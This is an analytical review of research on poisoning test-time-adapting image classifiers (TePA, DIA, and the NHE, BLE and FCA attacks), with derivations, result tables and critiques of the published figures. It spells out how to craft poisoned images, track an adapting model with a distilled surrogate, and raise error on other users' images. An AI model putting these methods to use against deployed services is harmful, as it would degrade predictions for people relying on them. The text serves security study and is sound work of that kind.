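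With TENT and RPL, a poisoned batch can keep changing the model after the model has processed it. Cong and colleagues run both methods with an optimiser momentum of 0.9, which is part of the target's own training procedure and separate from the attacker's gradient momentum. The gradient from one batch contributes at full strength to the first update, at 90% to the second and at 81% to the third. If adaptation continues long enough, these contributions add up to about ten times the first one. Clean batches add their own gradients, which may counteract the poisoned batch's effect.

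### Does high entropy cause large updates?

Su and colleagues argue that maximising entropy should work against methods such as TENT because high-entropy images produce large gradients when the model adapts. Cong and colleagues similarly attribute their results to the high adaptation losses of the poisoned images. But a high loss does not imply a large gradient. The gradient is the slope of the loss, and at the highest point of a smooth loss the slope is zero.

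To calculate the slope for entropy, let $z_c$ be the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability. The derivation needs the derivative of the softmax function, which *STAG* (2024), a paper on aligning gradients during adaptation, gives as

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_c} = p_j(\delta_{jc} - p_c)$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ and $c$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. In other words, raising the logit of one class raises its own probability and lowers all the others.

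The derivative of the entropy with respect to $p_j$ is $-(\ln p_j + 1)$. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -\sum_j (\ln p_j + 1)\,p_j(\delta_{jc} - p_c) = -p_c(\ln p_c + 1) + p_c \sum_j p_j(\ln p_j + 1)$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the last sum equals $1 - H$. This leaves

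$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = p_c\,(-\ln p_c - H)$$

The term $-\ln p_c$ is the surprisal of class $c$, which is higher when the model assigns that class a lower probability, and $H$ is the average surprisal over all classes. The gradient for a class depends on the difference between these two values. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the formula gives gradients of −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14, as in the earlier example of a TENT step.

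When the target assigns an image a probability of $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes, both $-\ln p_c$ and $H$ equal $\ln C$, so the gradient is zero for every logit. The gradient for the weights is zero too, because the chain rule multiplies the logit gradient by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The image therefore contributes nothing to TENT's update, even though its entropy is as high as possible.

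The next table shows the values leading up to that point. It again assumes ten classes, with the other nine sharing the remaining probability equally. The length of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

| Top probability | Entropy | Length of entropy gradient | RPL loss | Length of RPL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
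| 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 2.15 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

As the top probability falls, the entropy gradient grows until that probability reaches about 0.67, then shrinks. An image with a top probability of 0.2 has four times the entropy of one with 0.9 but only a third of the gradient. Entropy alone does not determine the gradient. If the target splits its probability equally between two classes and gives almost none to the rest, its entropy is only 0.69, yet the gradient is close to zero.

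Like TENT's gradient, RPL's peaks and then declines, but at uniform probabilities it is still about half its maximum, because RPL picks one class as the label even when all ten are tied. Near-uniform images can therefore keep changing an RPL model after they have almost stopped changing a TENT model. When predictions are more confident, RPL's gradients are much smaller than TENT's, about a quarter the size at a top probability of 0.9. Cong and colleagues attribute RPL's greater resistance to its narrower range of losses. That comparison is hard to interpret because the two losses have different scales, but RPL's smaller gradients at confident predictions also suggest greater resistance.

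An attack that worked perfectly on the target would thus partly defeat itself against TENT. An attacker who used the target's current weights to make every prediction uniform would produce images with no entropy gradient. The problem would not show up when PoiGen runs on the surrogate, because PoiGen normalises its gradients and keeps taking full steps however small the gradients become.

In practice, transfer was too weak for this to happen on average. In Cong and colleagues' chart of average batch entropy on a CIFAR-10 target, the scale ended near 0.8, far below the 2.30 of uniform predictions. For RPL, the scale ended near 0.25, compared with a loss of 1.05 for uniform predictions. If all the images in a batch had an entropy of 0.8 and followed the pattern in the table, each image's top probability would be about 0.84, where higher entropy still means a larger gradient. Su and colleagues'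 reason therefore seems to hold over the range the attack reached. However, the averages could come from a mix of confident and nearly uniform predictions, and the nearly uniform ones would contribute little.

The table also covers only the gradient with respect to the logits. The change to TENT's scale and shift parameters also depends on how strongly those parameters affect the logits, which varies between images. Entropy is therefore an imperfect guide to how much an image will change the model. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* compared entropy with the size of the full gradient for individual test images. Removing high-entropy images eliminated some of the large gradients, but some low-entropy images had large gradients too.

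Whether an update does harm depends on its direction as well as its size. Cong and colleagues found that ordinary corrupted images had higher losses than clean ones, yet TENT improved the same network's accuracy in fog by adapting to foggy images. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) includes a proof that lowering entropy by gradient descent can raise the largest probability, assuming the other probabilities all fall when the largest rises. So TENT strengthens whichever class the network rates most probable, which helps when that class is usually correct, as it is for moderately foggy pictures.

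Suppose a poisoned picture of a cat leads the target model to assign probabilities of 0.5 to "dog", 0.4 to "cat" and 0.0125 to each of the other eight classes. The entropy gradient is −0.23 for "dog", −0.09 for "cat" and 0.04 for each of the others. A descent step of size 1 on the logits would raise the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.54 and lower that of "cat" from 0.40 to 0.38. TENT changes parameters used for all images, so this may also shift the predictions for other people's pictures of cats.

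However, the entropy attack does not ensure that a wrong class gets the highest probability. Su and colleagues point out that an image can have very high entropy while the correct class is still slightly ahead. In that case, the target adapts towards the correct class, and RPL uses the correct label. Su and colleagues' attack a year later therefore also lowered the probability of the correct class, which requires the attacker to know what each seed image shows.

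## What the poisoned images did in the first experiments, 2023

High-entropy images do not necessarily push a model towards wrong answers, so TePA's effect has to be measured. Cong and colleagues attacked eight target models. Four were ordinary ResNets, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, and were tested with DUA, TENT and RPL. The other four were two-branch versions for TTT. The team measured accuracy on 1,000 test images at a time, either clean or with the most severe level of glass blur, fog or contrast loss.

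The default budget, 32/255, is unusually large, and smaller ones did less damage with all four methods. An accuracy near 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The published figures seem to be averages over several runs, since one pass over 1,000 images cannot give a result like 30.87%, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied.

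### Damage by method

TTT lost the most accuracy. A two-branch ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 62% of blurred images correctly before the attack, 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100. Another experiment continued to 400 poisoned images and ended at 24.0%, so most of the drop came early. Accuracy on clean images fell much less, from 93.5% to 86.6% after 100 poisoned images and to 80.4% after 400.

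TENT and RPL lost less accuracy, even with far more poison. After 40 poisoned batches (8,000 images), a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 using TENT had lost 12.53 points of accuracy on foggy images and 15.20 on low-contrast images. With RPL, it had lost 7.73 and 10.07. The first ten batches had almost no effect on TENT, whose accuracy on blurred images fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was more fragile, losing about 20 points on both clean and blurred images after 40 batches with TENT.

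To decide whether to adapt at all, an operator would compare the poisoned model with a frozen one. The frozen CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 scored 58.1% on blurred images. After 8,000 poisoned images, TENT scored 57.4% and RPL 59.6%, so the attack had roughly cancelled the benefit of adapting. On low-contrast images, much of the benefit remained. A ResNet-50 with RPL fell from 81.3% to 68.7%, but scored only 24.9% when frozen. On clean images, where adapting had no benefit, poisoned TENT scored 84.4% and the frozen network 93.0%. Poisoned TTT did far worse on blurred images than its frozen version.

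The measurement procedure flatters TENT and RPL, because it leaves out the immediate effect of poisoned images on the statistics of a shared batch.

Cong and colleagues think TTT is easier to attack because it updates the whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only the BN layers. That is plausible, but their experiments also differ in other ways. The surrogate for TTT resembled its targets more closely than the surrogate for TENT and RPL resembled theirs. TTT also updates after every image, so 100 poisoned images cause 100 updates, whereas 8,000 cause 40 in TENT, which updates once per batch.

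### Ordinary images can do damage too

A model might lose accuracy just from adapting to unusual images, even without an attacker. Cong and colleagues checked for this by adapting each model to one kind of image and testing it on another.

In the control experiment, adapting TTT to clean, foggy or low-contrast images left its accuracy on blurred images between 60.6% and 62.6%, so unfamiliar images alone do not explain its fall to 27% under poisoning. The gap between poisoned and control images was smaller for TENT. Adapting to low-contrast images lowered its accuracy on blurred images from 63.9% to 61.6%, about a third of the loss that 8,000 poisoned images caused.

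Cong and colleagues' figures for DUA contradict their conclusion that poisoned images consistently do the most damage. Low-contrast images reduced DUA's accuracy on blurred images from 58.1% to 39.3%, below the 42.0% it reached after 500 poisoned images. They also reduced its accuracy on clean images from 93.0% to 65.4%, the same as 100 poisoned images did. The paper doesn't say how many low-contrast images the control used.

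For TTT, TENT and RPL, Cong and colleagues do not compare their altered images with random noise of similar strength, though Szegedy and colleagues had made that comparison with digits. Random noise at 32/255 is strong enough that it might account for part of the damage.

### The drop from 76.20% to 41.83%

The abstract's main example is a target model whose accuracy falls from 76.20% to 41.83% after ten poisoned images. Cong and colleagues identify it as a TTT model in the preprint's introduction and again in the conference version.

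The drop from 76.20% to 41.83% almost certainly belongs to DUA, and the introduction is wrong to attribute it to TTT in both versions of the paper. The results section discusses the drop with reference to the chart for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and adapted with DUA, and the table of frozen models gives exactly 76.20% for that network on clean images. None of the four TTT targets started at that accuracy; they scored 93.7%, 92.8%, 71.4% and 65.2%. The chart for the TTT version of the same network has a clean-accuracy scale that runs only from 60% to 66%, so a fall to 41.83% would not fit on it.

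The evidence for transfer comes from the TTT, TENT and RPL experiments, where the fastest damage took 50 images. The paper's best-known number, ten images, comes from the attack on DUA, which uses only random noise and so doesn't test transfer.

DUA is fragile when newly deployed. Twenty noisy images reduced a new CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.0% to 77.5%. After the model had adapted to 500 ordinary images, 20 noisy ones reduced its accuracy only from 91.8% to 91.4%. An attacker who cannot choose when the images arrive would need luck to reach a model while it is this sensitive.

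Alongside its headline claim, the introduction states that a TTT model lost 6.13 points when a tenth of the stream was poisoned. This figure may be for one of the corrupted test sets. It is very unlikely to be for clean images, because TTT lost only 4.9 points on those even when half the stream was poisoned.

### Before, among or after other people's images

In practice, poisoned images would arrive mixed with other people's images. Cong and colleagues simulated this with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by giving each incoming image a fixed probability of being poisoned. After 100 images, TTT's accuracy on clean images was 93.4% with no poison, 88.5% with a probability of 0.5 and 86.6% with a probability of 0.8.

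In the TENT experiment, the researchers sent the model 40 batches in which a fifth of the images were poisoned. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on clean images, 6.6 on blurred ones, 4.9 in fog and 11.6 at low contrast. Part of this loss is improvement that the poison prevented. Without poison, 40 batches of blurred images raise TENT's accuracy on them from 63.9% to 68.9%. If the 6.6-point loss is measured from 68.9%, the poisoned model ended at about 62.3%, only 1.6 points below its starting accuracy.

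Poisoned images may harm TENT more when they are mixed with ordinary ones than when they arrive in separate blocks. Ten fully poisoned batches contained more poisoned images than the mixed stream, yet TENT lost only 3.1 points when 40 ordinary batches followed them and 1.6 when the ordinary batches came first. If each batch in the mixed stream contained both kinds of image, the poisoned ones would also have distorted the statistics used to compute updates from the ordinary ones. The paper does not test this explanation.

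The next experiments completely separated the two kinds of image. The table shows accuracy on blurred images. The "ordinary" images are also blurred, so adapting to them would normally help the model.

| Method | Images sent | Start | Ordinary only | Poison only | Poison, then ordinary | Ordinary, then poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 400 poisoned, 500 ordinary | 62.9% | 66.1% | 24.0% | 49.8% | 26.5% |
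| DUA | 500 of each | 58.1% | 67.0% | 42.0% | 66.2% | 44.4% |
| TENT | 40 batches of each | 63.9% | 68.9% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| RPL | 40 batches of each | 63.9% | 65.6% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 59.8% |

DUA's accuracy depends heavily on the order of the images. With 500 images of each kind, it is 66.17% if the poisoned images come first and 44.43% if they come last. The last 500 images replace most of the stored statistics, so they largely determine the result. TTT also depends strongly on recent images. TENT's results for the two orders differ by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

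Adapting to ordinary images beforehand protects TTT only a little. After 5,000 blurred images, its accuracy was 71.4%, a gain of 8.5 points. A hundred poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. The model still did better than a new one, which fell to 26.0% after the same attack, but its lead shrank as the number of poisoned images grew.

The conference's reviewers were also concerned that the experiments cover a short period in which the attacker sends many images, and that the share of poison in that period may be far higher than in all the images the model receives. This matters most for DUA, because an attacker has to keep sending poison to do it lasting damage.

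### How completely the models recovered

TTT recovered fully, but slowly. After 400 poisoned images, 50 ordinary blurred images did not improve its accuracy on such images, and 500 brought it only to 49.8%. It passed its starting accuracy between 500 and 2,000 images, and after 5,000 it reached 71.5%, practically the same as an unpoisoned model. Accuracy on clean images recovered faster, rising from 80.4% to 90.6% after 50 clean images.

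DUA recovered after receiving about as many ordinary images as poisoned ones. After 40 poisoned and 40 ordinary batches, TENT and RPL were still below their starting accuracy on blurred images, and TENT was 8 points below a model that had received only the ordinary batches. On clean images, TENT recovered to 88.8%, compared with 92.0% without the attack.

Cong and colleagues conclude that recovery is inevitable, and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. Their data support that conclusion for TTT and DUA, but show only partial recovery for TENT and RPL over the period tested. More ordinary images might have completed the recovery, since TTT was also far from recovered when it had received only slightly more ordinary images than poisoned ones. But full recovery is not guaranteed, because ordinary images do not automatically overwrite learned parameters.

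Conditions in the tests also favoured recovery, because every ordinary image had the same corruption as the test images. A real stream might change from fog to darkness before the model had recovered.

### An attack from inside the batch

Wu and colleagues tested the attack route that the TePA measurements left out. In their Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), the attacker adds images to a batch and knows the model's current weights and every other image in the batch.

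Each trial used one batch of 200 images with medium-severity corruption. In the targeted version, the researchers picked one image and one wrong class at random, and counted the attack as successful only if the model assigned the image to that class. They ran 375 trials on ImageNet-C and 750 on each of the smaller datasets, with six adaptation methods, including TENT, RPL and TeBN. TeBN replaces the stored BN statistics with those of the batch and makes no gradient update.

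The attacker has two nested problems to solve. The inner one is the adaptation itself, in which the model adjusts to whatever batch it gets. The outer one is to choose the malicious images so that the adjusted model makes the desired mistake. In symbols, with $B_a$ for the attacker's images, $B_b$ for everyone else's, $x_t$ for the chosen victim's image and $y_w$ for the wrong class,

$$\min_{B_a} \; L\big(f(x_t;\, \theta^*(B_a \cup B_b)),\, y_w\big)$$

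where $\theta^*$ is the model after adaptation. Wu and colleagues solve this in 500 small steps, each of which works as follows:

1. Put the current malicious images in the batch and compute the new BN statistics.
2. Compute the gradient update that the adaptation method would make to the scale and shift parameters.
3. Classify the victim's image with the resulting model and measure the loss for the wrong class.
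4. Find how that loss depends on the malicious pixels, and move each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers it.

The second step takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to differentiate through an update that is itself based on a gradient. In most experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore skip it and treat the scale and shift as unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses, as long as the method normalises with batch statistics.

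The main experiments allowed any change to the images that kept pixel values valid. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods.

| Dataset | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

Ten malicious images out of 200 were enough to control the prediction for a chosen ImageNet photograph in at least 92.8% of trials. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share of malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Differences in the networks' confidence may be part of the reason. Before any attack, the adapted ImageNet models misclassified 43% to 48% of the corrupted images, compared with about 11% on CIFAR-10-C, and Wu and colleagues found that more severe corruption made the attack easier. ImageNet photographs also have about 49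 times as many pixel values for the attacker to change.

Wu and colleagues measured the misclassification of other people's images separately from the 92.8% success rate, using an indiscriminate version of the attack that also requires those images' correct labels. On ImageNet-C, TENT's benign error rose by 16.8 points to 62.4% with 5% malicious images, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with 10%. On CIFAR-10-C, it took 20% malicious images to raise the error from 10.5% to 27.0%.

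The attack also works when its images look less suspicious. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded almost every time on ImageNet-C with TeBN. Another version, which disguised the changes as snow or fog, succeeded in 60% to 84% of trials with 20 malicious images. The attacker can also limit the damage to the rest of the batch by adding a loss term that rewards correct predictions on the other images. On CIFAR-10-C, this kept the success rate above 75% while lowering accuracy on those images by about 2 points.

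### Why DIA mostly measures shared statistics

A single channel shows how the malicious images affect the victim's. Suppose each image contributes one activation to the channel. Let $z_t$ be the victim's activation after normalisation, $z_m$ the malicious one after normalisation and $a_m$ the malicious one before it. If the batch has $n$ images and standard deviation σ,

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_m} = -\frac{1}{n\sigma}\,(1 + z_t z_m)$$

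The 1 in the brackets comes from the change in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation. (The expanded formula in Wu and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign instead of the plus, which appears to be a slip.) For example, suppose a batch of 200 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the victim's activation is 2 after normalisation. Raising a malicious activation that is at the batch mean lowers the victim's normalised activation at a rate of 0.01 per unit. If the malicious activation is four standard deviations above the mean, the rate is nine times as high. Extreme activations therefore give the attacker more influence per image, and a network with many BN layers gives the attacker many places to use them.

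The experiments confirm that most of the attack's effect comes through this route. TeBN makes no gradient update, yet the attack succeeded against it at least as often as against every other method, for every dataset and number of malicious images. Wu and colleagues also ran the full attack, including the second step. It took about ten times as long and usually changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. One of the larger changes was against TENT with 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, where adding the second step lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 82.8%.

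Larger gradient updates weakened the simplified attack. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the success rate against TENT fell from 75.7% to 52.0% when the researchers made the target's learning rate five times as high, and to 58.1% when they gave it five update steps per batch. They had prepared the images for a model whose scale and shift stayed unchanged, and both settings changed these parameters more. With 20 malicious images, the attack still succeeded every time.

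Unreliable images that are skipped in the gradient update still affect the batch statistics. Niu and colleagues' method, ETA, skips images this way. Wu and colleagues' attack on ETA succeeded in 81.6% of trials on ImageNet-C with ten malicious images. That was lower than the 98.7% against TENT, but on the two CIFAR datasets ETA was slightly easier to attack than TENT.

DIA and TePA therefore measure different kinds of harm, and their percentages cannot be ranked against each other. DIA computes new malicious images for every batch and measures their effect on that same batch, so it does not show how much damage would remain after the attacker left. In DIA, the attacker also needs time to add images after seeing the others in the batch.

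DIA also does not test transfer, because it uses the target model's own gradients. Wu and colleagues suggest that ensembles or random input changes might make the attack work on a model whose weights are secret, but they did not try either. A year later, Su and colleagues tested attackers who could see neither the current weights nor other users' images.

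## Retesting the attack under stricter assumptions, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Su and colleagues argued that unrealistic assumptions had made adaptive classifiers look more vulnerable than they are, and they retested DIA and TePA under stricter assumptions.

Under these rules, the attacker may know the target's architecture and initial weights, since an operator might start from a public model. The attacker never sees the current weights, and cannot see other users' images or use them to compute the poisoned ones. The attack must happen while the model is in use, and every image the attacker submits counts towards a limit, set as a fixed share of the stream.

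### Stricter than DIA, but not always stricter than TePA

The rules take away most of what made DIA powerful. Compared with TePA, they are looser in several respects:

| | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target's initial weights | Unknown | Known |
| Target's outputs | Not used | Full probabilities |
| Labels for the seed images | Not needed | Needed |
| Perturbation budget | 32/255 | 0.3, or about 77/255 |
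| Share of the stream that is poisoned | All of it in the main tests, a fifth to four fifths in mixed streams | Half by default |

Knowing the initial weights is a large advantage because the surrogate can start as an exact copy of the target, whereas Cong and colleagues had to rely on a VGG-11 resembling a ResNet. The perturbation budget, 77 steps out of 255, is also more than twice theirs. Su and colleagues say that the heavy corruption in their test images makes the changes harder to notice, but changes of that size would be obvious on a clean photograph. Their attacker's seed images also appear to come from the same corrupted test stream as other users' images, whereas a real attacker would have to guess whether those images were currently foggy or dark.

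The rule on timing excludes only part of the earlier evidence, because Cong and colleagues also tested streams in which poisoned images arrived among ordinary ones.

To include TePA in the comparison, Su and colleagues kept its entropy loss but computed the images on the target's own initial model, in 40 gradient steps and with the larger budget. They describe no gradient momentum or input diversification. This version uses more information about the target than the original did, so its results provide little evidence about transfer between different architectures. Su and colleagues' appendix is inconsistent about whether Cong and colleagues trained a separate surrogate with a different architecture, which is correct, or used the target's source model.

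### A surrogate that follows the target

Papernot and colleagues had imitated a frozen model in 2016. To keep up with one that changes, Su and colleagues update the surrogate after every poisoned batch:

1. The surrogate starts as a copy of the target's initial model.
2. The attacker alters a batch of seed images in 40 gradient steps on the surrogate.
3. The attacker submits each altered image once and records the probabilities that the target returns.
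4. The attacker trains the surrogate for ten steps to return similar probabilities for the same images, then prepares the next batch.

Training one model to reproduce another's probabilities is called distillation. If $p$ is the target's list of probabilities for an image and $\hat p$ the surrogate's, the distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{\hat p_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \hat p_c \ln\frac{\hat p_c}{p_c}$$

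Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the target gives cat, dog and ship probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two sums are 0.068 and 0.078, so the loss is 0.073. The loss would be zero if the models agreed exactly. Using only the first sum worked about as well.

The poisoned images damage the target, and the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's responses to them, so the operator sees no extra queries. But the attack requires the service to return full probabilities, and the surrogate is always a little out of date because the target keeps adapting to other people's images between the attacker's batches.

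### Making the damage spread

The attacker wants errors on images they cannot see. They could copy DIA, substituting their own clean images for the other users' images. Su and colleagues rejected this for two reasons. The easiest way to cause errors on images in the same batch is to distort the batch statistics, which does not affect images in other batches. The clean images would also use up half of the attacker's share of the stream.

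Under the stricter assumptions, the attack computes its loss on the poisoned images themselves and requires their features to resemble those of ordinary images. If the intermediate layers respond similarly to both kinds of image, a wrong association that the model learns from the poisoned images should also affect ordinary ones.

For each image and each layer, the attacker measures the mean and covariance of the features over all positions in the image, before and after the alteration. The constraint is a KL divergence between two normal distributions with those means and covariances, averaged over the layers. For a single channel, it is

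$$\ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where μ and σ describe the seed image and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the poisoned one. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the alteration moves the mean to 3, the divergence is 2. Moving the mean to 2.1 costs only 0.02.

In theory the divergence must be zero, but the implementation uses a penalty weight for each layer that starts at zero and rises as long as the features differ. The constraint therefore tightens over the 40 steps but is never exact. The theoretical argument compares the attack loss on two sets of images whose distributions match. It does not quantify how much damage transfers when they match only roughly, so support for the constraint has to come from experiments.

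### High entropy without the true class

High entropy alone doesn't ensure that the target learns something wrong. Su and colleagues therefore aim for a distribution that gives the true class a probability of zero and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With $K$ classes and true class $y$, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{NHE}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne y} \ln p_c$$

They call this the notch high-entropy (NHE) attack.

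The entropy gradient from the section on TePA explains why the notch matters. Take a target with ten classes, and suppose that a poisoned image leaves the true class slightly ahead at 0.12 and the others at 0.098 each. A TENT step of size 1 on the logits then raises the true class's logit by 0.022, so the image teaches the model the right answer. If the true class is at 0.01 and the others are at 0.11, the step lowers its logit by 0.024. The entropy is nearly the same in both cases, at 2.30 and 2.23, but the update goes the other way. (If the attack reached its goal exactly, the gradient would be zero and TENT would learn nothing, as with perfectly uniform predictions.)

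The effect on RPL is more direct: once the attacker has pushed the true class to the bottom, the model's pseudo-label is always wrong.

### Confident errors, spread over the classes

Because EATA and SAR skip high-entropy images, they may never learn from NHE images. The second loss therefore makes the model confidently wrong. Maximising cross-entropy, the obvious way to do this, tends to push images of every kind towards whichever wrong class the model already favours. This makes some adaptation methods collapse, but EATA and ROID give less weight to repetitive predictions, so they largely ignore such images.

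The balanced low-entropy (BLE) attack assigns each true class its own wrong class. To choose the pairs, the attacker keeps a running table of how much probability the surrogate gives to each wrong class for images of each true class. If "cat" is the most probable wrong class for both dogs and ships, only one of them can be assigned "cat". The attacker then minimises $-\ln p_{m(y)}$, where $m(y)$ is the wrong class assigned to $y$. Su and colleagues describe the choice as an optimal assignment, but their pseudocode picks the strongest remaining pair each time, which does not always give the best overall set.

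An attacker who doesn't know which adaptation method the target uses would have to guess which of the two losses to use.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

The targets adapted to each corruption in turn, at its highest severity, and the attacker's batches were spread evenly through the stream. The table gives the benign error when half the stream is poisoned. TTAC updates the whole feature extractor to realign its features with those of the training data.

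| Method | No attack | Adapted DIA | Adapted TePA | NHE | BLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 26.04% | 33.78% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 21.87% | 22.36% | 72.40% | 51.99% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 23.37% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 18.56% | 17.75% | 18.67% | 34.00% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.46% | 19.53% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 16.57% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
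| ROID | 16.37% | 17.77% | 18.76% | 17.00% | 19.06% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adapting classifiers are more robust than researchers had believed. The results for the two older attacks are consistent with this, as are those for CoTTA and ROID under every attack in the table. The results for TENT and RPL under NHE are not, because both methods misclassify almost three quarters of other people's images. Cong and colleagues had not tested CoTTA or ROID, so the low figures for those two methods do not correct anything they had reported.

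A frozen model misclassified 43.81% of the same images. For an operator who expected such an attack, freezing the model would be better than running TENT or RPL, and slightly better than running EATA. The other four methods did much better than the frozen model, even under the attack that hurt them most.

As intended, NHE did the most damage to TENT and RPL, which learn from every image, and BLE did the most damage to the methods that filter or reweight images. This pattern is less clear on other datasets. On CIFAR-100-C, NHE raised SAR's error to 56.09% and BLE raised it only to 43.25%, although SAR is supposed to skip high-entropy images.

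Half the stream is a lot for one attacker to supply, but with only a tenth, NHE still raised TENT's error from 20.72% to 39.20%. With a fifth, the error reached 62.19%. The other adaptation methods were much less sensitive at these shares. With a tenth of the stream, BLE raised EATA's error from 17.99% to 22.20% and SAR's from 18.95% to 19.90%. Concentrating the poisoned batches in a short period instead of spreading them out made little difference on average.

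### Larger images and more classes

On ImageNet-C, the gap between the old and new attacks shrinks and sometimes reverses. The last column gives results for ordinary adversarial examples, which maximise cross-entropy on the initial model.

| Method | No attack | Adapted TePA | NHE | BLE | Ordinary adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 63.49% | 75.36% | 78.03% | 68.04% | 62.64% |
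| SAR | 61.26% | 64.90% | 72.58% | 64.31% | 61.66% |
| CoTTA | 63.02% | 62.84% | 63.84% | 66.40% | 68.83% |
| ROID | 53.42% | 59.78% | 57.72% | 57.10% | 59.89% |

Against TENT, adapted TePA came within three points of NHE. Against CoTTA and ROID, the ordinary adversarial examples did more damage than either new attack. Even under attack, every method had a lower error on these images than the frozen model's 82.08%.

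The CIFAR-100-C results need more caution, because TENT's error there was 60.25% even without an attacker, compared with 46.23% for the frozen model. An older poisoning method, which alters each image to resemble the next class in the list, reduced TENT's error to 33.87%. Adapting over the long stream was evidently making TENT worse, and the poisoned images somehow prevented this. NHE raised the error to 92.08%, far above all of these figures, but TENT was already failing before the attack.

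### Where the extra damage comes from

Su and colleagues also computed the poisoned images on three models: the target's initial model, the distilled surrogate and the live target. The table gives the benign error on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR. Without an attack, the average is 18.90%.

| Attack loss | Feature constraint | Initial model | Distilled surrogate | Live target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
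| NHE | No | 35.43% | 38.07% | 37.81% |
| NHE | Yes | 26.38% | 42.72% | 42.46% |
| BLE | No | 19.29% | 20.03% | 23.45% |
| BLE | Yes | 27.74% | 42.02% | 45.48% |

With the feature constraint, the distilled surrogate was as good as the live target for NHE and 3.5 points worse for BLE. Hiding the current weights therefore gave little protection against an attacker who had the initial weights and could see the outputs.

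For TENT, though, most of the improvement over TePA comes from a much simpler change, a loss that excludes the true class. Adapted TePA and the plainest version of NHE both use the initial model and no feature constraint, and differ only in the loss. Excluding the true class raised TENT's error from 33.78% to 63.00%. Switching to the distilled surrogate raised it to 72.77%, and the feature constraint added one more point. An attacker with the initial weights and some labelled images could do most of this damage without seeing the target's outputs.

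BLE, by contrast, did almost nothing without the constraint, even when computed on the live target. With the constraint, the error more than doubled when BLE was computed on the distilled surrogate. Su and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned images' features, which, without the constraint, lie far from those of ordinary images. Small gradients may also contribute, since a very confident prediction produces almost no entropy gradient, and the constraint may keep predictions on the poisoned images from becoming that confident. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

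The attack sometimes worked better with the initial model than with the distilled surrogate. On CIFAR-100-C, NHE without the constraint averaged 54.54% on the initial model and 48.44% on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the constraint to NHE on the initial model weakened the attack. The surrogate and the constraint seem to depend on each other, at least for high-entropy images.

In all these tests, the surrogate starts with the target's own weights. Neither this study nor the original one shows whether distillation could turn a VGG-11 into an equally good surrogate for an adapting ResNet.

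### An attack that needs no labels

The indiscriminate version of DIA needs the correct labels of other people's images, whereas the attack by Su and colleagues needs only the labels of the attacker's own images, and those labels are easy to get. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider who could read other people's images would see only the model's predictions for them. When they gave DIA these predictions instead of the correct labels, the attack almost stopped working.

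Their alternative, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), draws on a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, the final features of images in the same class gather tightly around a class average, and the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest. FCA tries to undo this arrangement for the other users' images. It alters the attacker's images so as to:

- move each other image's features away from the average of its predicted class;
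- draw the features of all classes towards the average of the whole batch;
- make the features after the model's update as different as possible from those before it.

The last of these matters most. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised TENT's error to 33.11% when used alone, compared with 37.95% for the full attack.

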